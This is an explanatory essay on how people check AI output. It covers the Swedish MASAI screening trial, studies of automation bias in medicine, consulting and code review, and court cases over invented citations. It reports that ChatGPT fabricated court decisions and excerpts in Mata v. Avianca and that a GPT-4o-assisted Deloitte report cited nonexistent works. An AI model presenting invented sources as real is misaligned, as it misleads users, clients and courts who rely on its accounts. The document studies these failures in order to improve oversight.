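Professionals make many mistakes without AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor because the debtor never responded. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and must verify more than a dozen legal requirements. A tool with a 2% error rate might be an improvement here, even if that rate looks alarming in isolation.

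The strongest evidence that people can safely rely more on AI comes from breast screening. In the MASAI trial, researchers led by Kristina Lång at Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, a commercial AI program marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The trial reserved the second reading, which is expensive, for the women who seemed most likely to have cancer.

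Radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% fewer readings to do. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that higher detection is reassuring only if interval cancers, those that surface between screening rounds, don't increase. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), the trial's final analysis, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women over two years in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

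The researchers showed that the AI method was no more than 20% worse on this measure, as they had set out to do, but not that it was better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers. The count is correct (82 against 93), but chance could easily produce a difference of 11.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Some of the extra cancers found in the AI group might never have caused illness, but finding them still raises sensitivity. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

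Other screening studies had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and about the same share of women had to return for more tests. Since PRAIM was not a randomised trial, other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study also assessed AI without any radiologist. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists did, with a ratio of 0.98. In MASAI, however, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so its results support replacing many second readings but not removing the radiologist.

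### People who overrule a better system

When an AI is better at a task than the person using it, giving the person the final say can make the result worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Measured by Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the combinations did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

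People and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when people were stronger (g = 0.46). One group of experimenters found both patterns using the same design on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. At classifying photographs of birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it.

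The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few involved the assistants that professionals now use. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed list of options. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together slightly outperformed the better of the two working alone, but the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Drafting a contract is closer to this second kind of task. "The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because a hospital can choose the better one only after it has tested both.

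Several newer medical studies of language models show the same pattern. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The physicians may have dismissed good advice or asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't measure why they gained so little. In a later randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with AI beat doctors with conventional resources, but the trial didn't show that they beat the AI alone.

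*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports how often physicians wrongly rejected or wrongly accepted an AI's advice. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources given by CORA, a system that searches medical texts before it answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physician took the correct advice in 110 of these, which leaves 61 missed corrections. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician made a harmful switch to a wrong answer in 17.

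These counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians who had copied every answer would have done better than these physicians did with their own judgment. But their knowledge was still useful, because they had started with the right answer in 48 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong. If they had always known whether to believe themselves or CORA, they would have reached 94%. They kept 31 right answers by resisting CORA but missed 61 others the same way. They were also much worse at resisting a wrong answer when a cited source seemed to support it, so the fact that a tool shows its sources is not enough reason to assume a high d. The questions were multiple-choice and involved no real patients.

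*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also reports that physicians were reluctant to change their diagnoses. When their first diagnosis was wrong, they corrected it after AI advice in only 35% to 47% of cases. These low rates overstate under-reliance if the AI's advice was also wrong in some of those cases.

Worledge and colleagues got more encouraging results when they had law students review the same kind of debt case, some with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and some without. The assistant marked whether each of seven legal requirements was met and linked each answer to the relevant passage in the court file. Students who used it were about five percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though those differences could be due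 to chance. On the seventh, they scored 91% and the assistant scored 93%.

CORA also supplied sources, so citations alone can't explain why the students did better. The type of question probably matters more. A student who wants to know whether a sworn declaration gives the date of the last payment can look at the highlighted line, but a dermatologist reading a textbook passage about the right disease still has to judge whether it settles the case. The students' check took little effort and was likely to work, and it rarely required them to weigh their own opinion against the assistant's.

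### From mammograms to general assistants

MASAI tested a single program that answered one question about one kind of image, so it gives no estimate of e for a general assistant that summarises contracts or proposes diagnoses.

The form of the output differs too. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI has helped in mammography partly because a radiologist can check a flagged area by looking at it. Checking a fluent diagnosis, he suggests, takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, so a doctor may not be able to tell when to accept it. Everett's trial weakens the broader suggestion that AI doesn't help doctors with open-ended diagnosis, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty of checking the AI's answers.

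General models can also remind professionals of things they have left out. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians working alone met only 50.5% of guideline recommendations, mostly because they omitted tests, treatments or safety checks. On specialist cases, AI help raised the figure from 30.2% to 60.4% and led to very few harmful changes. Nine physicians are too few to settle much, and following guidelines does not guarantee that patients get better. But a doctor can judge a suggested blood test without accepting a whole diagnosis, and one of the nine rejected a suggestion to start a thyroid drug before the confirmatory test.

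The method is the part of MASAI that carries over best. A law firm could choose one kind of memo, compare work done with and without the tool, and count the errors. The more a mistake would cost, the more testing the firm needs before it can stop checking. With the $50 check that finds 90% of errors and a loss of $20,000, it can stop only if e is below about 0.28%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take nearly 1,100 properly checked memos without a single serious error, all of the same kind and from the same version of the tool. If a mistake would cost only $500, the threshold rises to about 11%, and 26 memos without a serious error would be enough. A firm can therefore justify leaving much of its low-stakes work unchecked after a modest test, but when mistakes are expensive, it will usually be cheaper to keep checking than to prove that it can stop.

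## Why people accept wrong advice, and what makes them check better

A check finds errors only if the person doing it is still looking for them, so the chance that it finds one (*d* in the checking rule) depends as much on the person as on the check. It changes with her workload, how often the tool has been right lately and what output she has already seen from it. One reason for a low *d* is automation bias, a term from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied pilots. It means that people rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information themselves.

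### Following wrong advice and missing what the tool left out

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which she misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. A litigator makes an error of commission if the tool's memo puts the deadline for suing a builder at six years when it is four, and she repeats this to her client. She makes an error of omission if the memo leaves out the builder's written agreement to extend the deadline and she doesn't look for one.

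The usual check on a legal memo, opening the cases it cites, is much better at finding errors in what the memo says than at finding omissions, because nothing in the memo leads to the missing agreement. Suppose half the serious errors in a firm's memos are omissions, and the citation check finds 90% of the others but no omissions, so its real *d* is 45%. With a 2% error rate and a $20,000 loss, the $50 check still prevents an expected $180 in losses. The firm should keep it, but the check will miss more than half the serious errors. To find omissions, the litigator would have to list the issues herself before reading the memo, which is much of the work she hoped to avoid.

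Most experiments measure commission, because researchers can easily plant a wrong answer and count who repeats it. Much less is known about omission.

### What professionals did when the advice was wrong

The best-known experiment, from 2023, used GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it. On 18 tasks of a kind GPT-4 did well, such as developing a new product and planning its launch, the consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The researchers also wrote a business case that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong because it required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. According to an online summary of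 the study, 84.5% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

Published accounts differ on how much less accurate consultants were when they used AI. The abstract of the 2026 journal version says that AI users were 19% less likely to be right, while MIT Sloan reports a fall of 19 percentage points. The group results support MIT Sloan's version, because the two AI groups averaged about 65%, which is 19 points below the 84.5% for the group without AI. In relative terms, the fall is about 23%. The researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the figure measures how much accuracy falls when the tool is wrong, not how often consultants meet such cases.

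Radiologists did even worse when given wrong suggestions from a supposed AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

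| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group, which had only five members, still got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Every scan came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how well the radiologists would have done on those 12 scans without one. Some of the scans may have been hard to read even without a misleading suggestion.

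These results are compatible with the Swedish screening trial, in which radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. Suppose one of the least experienced readers would rate 70% of scans correctly by herself. If she responded to suggestions as that group did, the tool would still improve her ratings if it was right on more than about 84% of scans. Automation bias makes each wrong suggestion more harmful, but whether the tool does harm overall depends on how often it is wrong.

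In a later trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and access to chatbot advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 21). All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

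In these three studies, the researchers chose or wrote the errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI that made its own errors. They showed 20 tissue images to 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, and asked what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate before they run genetic tests on a tumour, and experts often disagree about it. The participants first worked alone and, two weeks later, repeated the task with the AI's estimate on screen. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

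On average, the estimates were closer to the truth with AI. But some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells, and the result was less favourable when Rosbach and colleagues checked only whether each estimate met that threshold. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, a participant moved from one side of the threshold to the other to agree with the AI. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

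Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that an older review found in other medical fields. But the denominator includes every case in which the AI was right and nobody could have been misled. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, harmful switches made up only 2.3% of all decisions, but 35% of those in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. A hospital needs the second figure to estimate how much damage its tool's errors will do.

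The 38 may also include changes that had nothing to do with the AI. Someone who estimates 27% one day might well say 23% two weeks later. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so it didn't measure how often this happens.

### Why attention slips

People have limited attention, and they tend to take it away from whatever seems to be working. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that people monitor automation worst when other tasks compete for their attention. They found the problem in experts as well as novices. A busy doctor who only glances at the software's advice may be acting reasonably with any one patient, but over many patients she will sometimes accept wrong advice. But Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found automation bias even in people with only one task,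 possibly because the output was hard to verify.

Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a memo is a different task, but a lawyer who has found no errors in her last 200 memos has a similar reason to stop expecting them.

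A better tool can therefore make its users worse at catching its mistakes. If the improvement is modest, they can end up worse off overall. Suppose a tool is wrong 2% of the time and its users catch 90% of the errors, so that 0.2% of outputs are wrong and uncaught. If a new version halves the error rate to 1% and the users, now less alert, catch only 70%, the share rises to 0.3%. If the new version instead cuts the error rate to 0.2%, the users can't be worse off than before, even if they stop checking.

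Fluent wording removes clues that readers used to rely on. A junior's muddled paragraph often shows that she didn't understand the case, but a language model writes equally clear prose whether or not its answer is right. In the consulting experiment, graders preferred the written recommendations of consultants who had used AI even when the recommendation was wrong. Code reviewers have lost a similar clue. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers who review a lot of code at a large multinational company. Reviewers there used to check a trusted colleague's work less closely, but now they often can't tell how much of it the colleague wrote or even read. One said that every change needs the scrutiny an intern's code would get.

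People who doubt an answer may still accept it after asking the same tool about it. Liu and colleagues planted false statements in a GPT-4 chatbot's replies and logged what 77 participants, recruited at two universities, did while they answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who missed more of the false statements tended to skip the instructions and paste in whole sections with little editing. Some doubted a false statement and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but then accepted the statement anyway. Participants who caught more read the task carefully first and worked more independently once they had verified a reply. These are correlations, and more careful people may both read instructions and catch errors.

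The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave their participants ten seconds per image for half of the images. Harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280. With the countdown, participants moved further towards the AI's estimate, covering on average 54% of the distance from their own estimate, against 48% without it. The harmful changes also left them further from the truth, by 28 percentage points on average instead of 19, but with only 19 cases in each group, that difference could easily be chance. A countdown on a web page is also a poor substitute for the pressure pathologists face at work, which comes from the number of cases still to do.

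### More code than reviewers can read

Software companies offer the clearest view of how such a pile affects checking, because their systems record who reviewed what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A merged pull request is a proposed code change that the company has accepted. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

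The engineers reached the target in the tenth month. By then the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, partly because more developers were contributing, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The table converts the researchers' percentages into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
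| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more code than before, even though the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Each reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, roughly three a month for the median reviewer, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read the code they approved without comment, since good code may not need any. But it would be surprising if they gave each change as much attention as before when they approved twice as many this way and the changes were larger.

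The company's records contain no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss security holes, outages and code that later proves hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or human review may never have caught many bugs. The damage may also take longer than a few months to appear. The data, which come from a single company unusually enthusiastic about AI, can't distinguish between these possibilities.

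Some developers elsewhere say their own code reviews have become less thorough. Newman and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 2,590 developers at the same multinational company in July and August 2026. Of those asked, 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time. 47% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said it happened less often. One interviewee said that colleagues who submit code "want an approval, they don't want a review".

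Other answers sound more reassuring. In the same survey, 89% of those asked how they respond to AI-generated review comments said they checked whether the comments were valid. The practitioners surveyed by de Souza Santos and colleagues also mostly said they verified AI output. But that questionnaire asked about attitude: whether they would be comfortable using AI-written code in production without human review. A developer can sincerely answer no and still approve changes without reviewing them properly. The logs studied by He and colleagues come from a different company, so the difference between the log and survey figures doesn't measure how much people overstate their checking. Still, a firm that wants to know whether its staff check AI output should look at its logs before sending out a questionnaire.

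Developers' own answers suggest that AI reviewers have not solved the problem of too much code to review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% had used AI to review code, and most respondents thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. The measures respondents rated as most helpful included managers making time for review and a rule that developers must check their own code before sending it to a colleague. The rule makes sense because nearly a quarter of respondents said that, at least half the time, they met developers who couldn't explain their own changes. These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not test whether any of these measures reduced the number of bugs.

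### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who commit to their own answer first can compare the AI's answer with it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of getting people to think before they accept advice, such as having them wait or ask for it. The 199 online participants chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They followed wrong advice less often under these designs than when the AI simply gave its answer with an explanation. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the people who benefited were mainly those who enjoy effortful thinking.

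A small study found a further drawback to deciding first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, though they took no longer over the task. Deciding first made them more independent, but no better at telling good advice from bad. That would help someone who accepts too much advice, but not the physicians in the dermatology experiment who ignored CORA's correct advice after first answering alone.

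The order of work matters more for omissions. A litigator who lists the issues before she opens the memo can notice if the memo leaves one out. The experiments above don't test this benefit directly, but it is the best reason for a lawyer to do the extra work.

### Explanations and expressions of doubt

Explanations often make people more willing to accept an AI's advice without making them better at judging it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations raised the chance that people accepted an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a persuasive explanation can give users unjustified confidence, since it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

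*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) shows when explanations help. In five experiments with 731 participants, people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people followed wrong advice. On hard mazes, where tracing the route unaided took effort, people followed wrong advice less often when an explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less, and people checked more when a correct answer paid more. This fits the checking rule, because a good explanation lowers *c*, the effort of checking, and a larger reward raises what the person stands to lose by not checking.

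The same idea helps explain why the law students who reviewed debt cases did well with an assistant that linked its answers to the court file. Product makers should therefore judge an explanation by how quickly it lets a user spot a wrong answer. Users can spot an error faster from a highlighted date in a sworn declaration than from three paragraphs of plausible reasoning.

A tool's answers can also be worded to show uncertainty. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person expressions of uncertainty, participants agreed with them less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. Participants still accepted some of the engine's wrong answers.

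A tool's expressions of doubt are useful only if they are more likely to appear on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose 2% of a firm's memos contain a serious error that would cost $2,000, and the usual $50 check finds 90% of errors. Checking a memo is worth only $36, so the firm should check none. Now suppose the tool marks 10% of the memos as doubtful, and these contain 60% of the errors. The error rate among the marked memos is 12%, and checking each of them is worth $216. If the tool had marked 10% at random, checking a marked memo would still be worth only $36. Liu and colleagues note that such signals are often poorly calibrated, meaning that the tool's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right.

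Sweden's breast screening trial used this method successfully with real patients. It reserved second readings for the scans with the highest risk scores, and nobody had to persuade the radiologists to be more vigilant. The evidence for most of the other remedies comes only from experiments with volunteers or small groups of professionals.

### Training and planted errors

Telling people about a tool's weaknesses does little by itself. The consultants who got an overview of how to use GPT-4 did worse on the misleading case (60.0%) than those who got GPT-4 alone (70.6%), perhaps because the overview made them more confident in the tool. The planted errors lowered the Pakistani physicians' scores even after 20 hours of training, though the training may have reduced the harm, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from older studies that training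 and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

Letting people see the tool fail looks more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated control system with a program that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the program give wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice. They could still follow a wrong diagnosis, because a person can gather the right information and misinterpret it. The experiment was small, and its participants were not professionals.

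Because real threats are rare, airports continue this kind of training during ordinary work. Their software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then tells the screener whether she noticed them. In later laboratory experiments, Wolfe and his colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets afterwards, when they were rare.

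A law firm could do the same with memos, by changing a date or removing an important case before a lawyer reviews the draft. The firm would have to record every planted error and make sure none reached a client. Lawyers would lose some time to the drills, and many would resent being tested. Errors that are too obvious would also teach them to look for the wrong things. But the firm would learn what share of errors its checks find, which is hard to discover any other way. If lawyers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the firm could estimate *d* at 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. If it planted both false statements and omissions, it could also find out whether its lawyers are worse at noticing omissions.

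## Errors that reached courts, clients and official reports

A firm that doesn't plant errors to test its checks usually learns that one has failed only when an opponent, a judge or an outside reader finds the mistake. Court judgments give the most detailed accounts of such failures, because judges ask who wrote a document, who signed it and what each person did to check it.

### Mata v. Avianca

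Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had filed it too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched the response with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions that seemed to support Mata. Schwartz could not appear in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel found that LoDuca had read it only for style and had not read any of the cases it cited. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, who had been his colleague for more than 25 years.

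Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions. LoDuca passed their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz searched for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it either, but he assumed that ChatGPT had a source he couldn't reach. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, Schwartz attached excerpts that also came from ChatGPT, and LoDuca signed again. Reading the excerpts would probably have exposed the problem, because *Varghese* began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's claim that an airline had refused to let him board.

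Two lawyers handled the document, but they did not check it independently. If two people each catch 80% of errors independently, 4% of errors get past both, compared with 20% if the second person signs because he trusts the first.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to Mata and to every judge named as author of a fake decision. He found bad faith largely because they had stood by the decisions after others questioned them. He also dismissed Mata's suit, according to the legal news site Above the Law. His order briefly spread the error further because he attached the fake *Varghese* opinion as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both reproduced the opinion's text at first, with links to the other fake cases, and removed it within days.

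### Ayinde v. Haringey

In the best-known English case involving false citations, Frederick Ayinde, who was homeless, wanted the High Court to review Haringey council's failure to give him temporary housing. His barrister signed a document that cited five cases that did not exist. *The insider* (Regan, 2025) notes that there is no accepted explanation of where they came from, so it is not known which tool, if any, produced them. Haringey Law Centre, which had instructed the barrister, relied on her work. Either of them could have found the problem by searching for the case names.

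The council's lawyers searched for the cited cases and asked for copies. The law centre treated the false citations as minor slips. Ritchie (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. The court then held a hearing on whether to begin contempt proceedings, according to Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025), a statement by the law centre's lawyers. The barrister denied using AI to draft the document, but in the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), two judges concluded that she had either used it or deliberately cited fake cases. They chose not to begin contempt proceedings but referred her to her regulator.

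In Al-Haroun, which the judges heard at the same time, the client had done the legal research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Clients usually expect experts to have checked their own reports. In 2025 Australia's employment department published Deloitte's review of a computer system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The review cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Both Deloitte and the department had the chance to look up the references, but it was Chris Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, who caught the problem after he saw a reference to an implausible book attributed to a colleague.

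Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It also agreed to refund part of the $440,000 fee, according to a news report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The department said the recommendations had not changed. They may well have been sound, but readers of the first version could not tell which claims were based on real evidence, and those without Rudge's knowledge of the field would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

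### A victim's statement written by Copilot

In a 2026 case, the tool seems to have done what its user wanted. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes a prosecution for grievous bodily harm. The investigating police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in the case and asked it to write a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime has affected someone. The officer told it to make the statement as "tear-jerking" as possible to secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal refused to let the offender challenge a four-year sentence, but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The police took the officer off frontline duty.

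A victim's statement is harder to check than a citation, which anyone can look up, because a judge can't easily tell whether the victim chose the words. Medical notes can also be hard to check. A Canadian Broadcasting Corporation story from May 2026, reposted on home.social, reports that evaluators in Ontario found serious errors in transcripts from 20 AI note-taking programs intended for doctors. Once doctors use such a program with patients, the doctor and the patient may be the only people who can compare the note with what they said.

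### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, maintains the most widely cited list of court decisions about AI-invented material. The list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, though Charlotin makes an exception for some judicial decisions where AI use remained unconfirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026.

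Most of the American cases involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the entries on 12 October and found 1,492 from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Only 116 of the lawyers' 587 cases record a professional sanction.

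The worldwide figures now seem to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and Charlotin largely credits better AI models. But some of the fall may come from delays in finding decisions. Charlotin's database now has 1,390 cases from 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, and 944 from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the whole database at about 712 decisions in the last days of 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then. Late additions will probably raise the third-quarter figure by more than the first-quarter one, and could close the gap of 86 cases between them.

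Other counts differ too. UNC Law Library reported that in early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

### How often specialist legal tools are wrong

The database provides little evidence about which tools are safest. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, though ChatGPT may lead the list simply because more lawyers use it. Roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. In one of these, *Farris*, a lawyer acknowledged to a federal appeals court in April 2026 that he had used CoCounsel, the product in the litigator's example.

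Controlled tests give better estimates of how often these tools make errors. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, counting any answer that was false or cited a source that did not support it. Some questions were deliberately difficult, such as those that assumed something false about the law, so the rate in everyday work may have been lower. But even at 17%, a $50 check that finds 90% of errors is worth making if an error would cost more than about $330.

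Those results are out of date, because the researchers tested the tools in 2024 and the companies have since rebuilt them. Vals AI, an evaluation company, published a later independent test in October 2025. *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*, an article by the law firm DK Law, reports that ChatGPT scored 80% on the test's structured legal research questions and human lawyers scored 71%. Vals AI also tested three specialist products from smaller companies, but not those of Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis, so the test can't show whether those two companies' tools have improved since the Stanford study. Vendors' own statements are a poor substitute for independent testing. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises Charlotin's finding that most of the vendors he tracked overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least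 implicitly.

### The missing denominator

Calculating an error rate from a count of court decisions requires knowing how many documents lawyers prepared with AI and what share of the faulty ones courts caught. Vaquill counted 361 American decisions involving lawyers for 2026. If lawyers had filed 10 million documents with AI help and courts had caught half of those with invented material, the error rate would be about 0.007%. If lawyers had filed only 100,000 such documents and courts had caught one faulty document in twenty, it would be about 7%.

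A study of 4.5 million American federal civil lawsuits estimated that one in five complaints now contains AI-generated text, according to The Decoder.

How many fake citations courts catch depends heavily on whether opposing lawyers check them. Lawyers for Avianca and Haringey council looked up the cases cited against their clients because they wanted to defeat the argument. A post by Currier quotes an *ABA Journal* report that courts have admonished other lawyers for missing fake citations in their opponents' filings. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes a Georgia case in which a judge sided with a party that had apparently relied on fake citations. An appeals court later vacated the order.

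Opponents also have no reason to point out mistakes that help them. If a litigator's memo leaves out the builder's written agreement to extend the deadline, the builder's lawyers are unlikely to mention it. The client may settle for too little without learning why. Advice that never reaches a court has no opponent to examine it.
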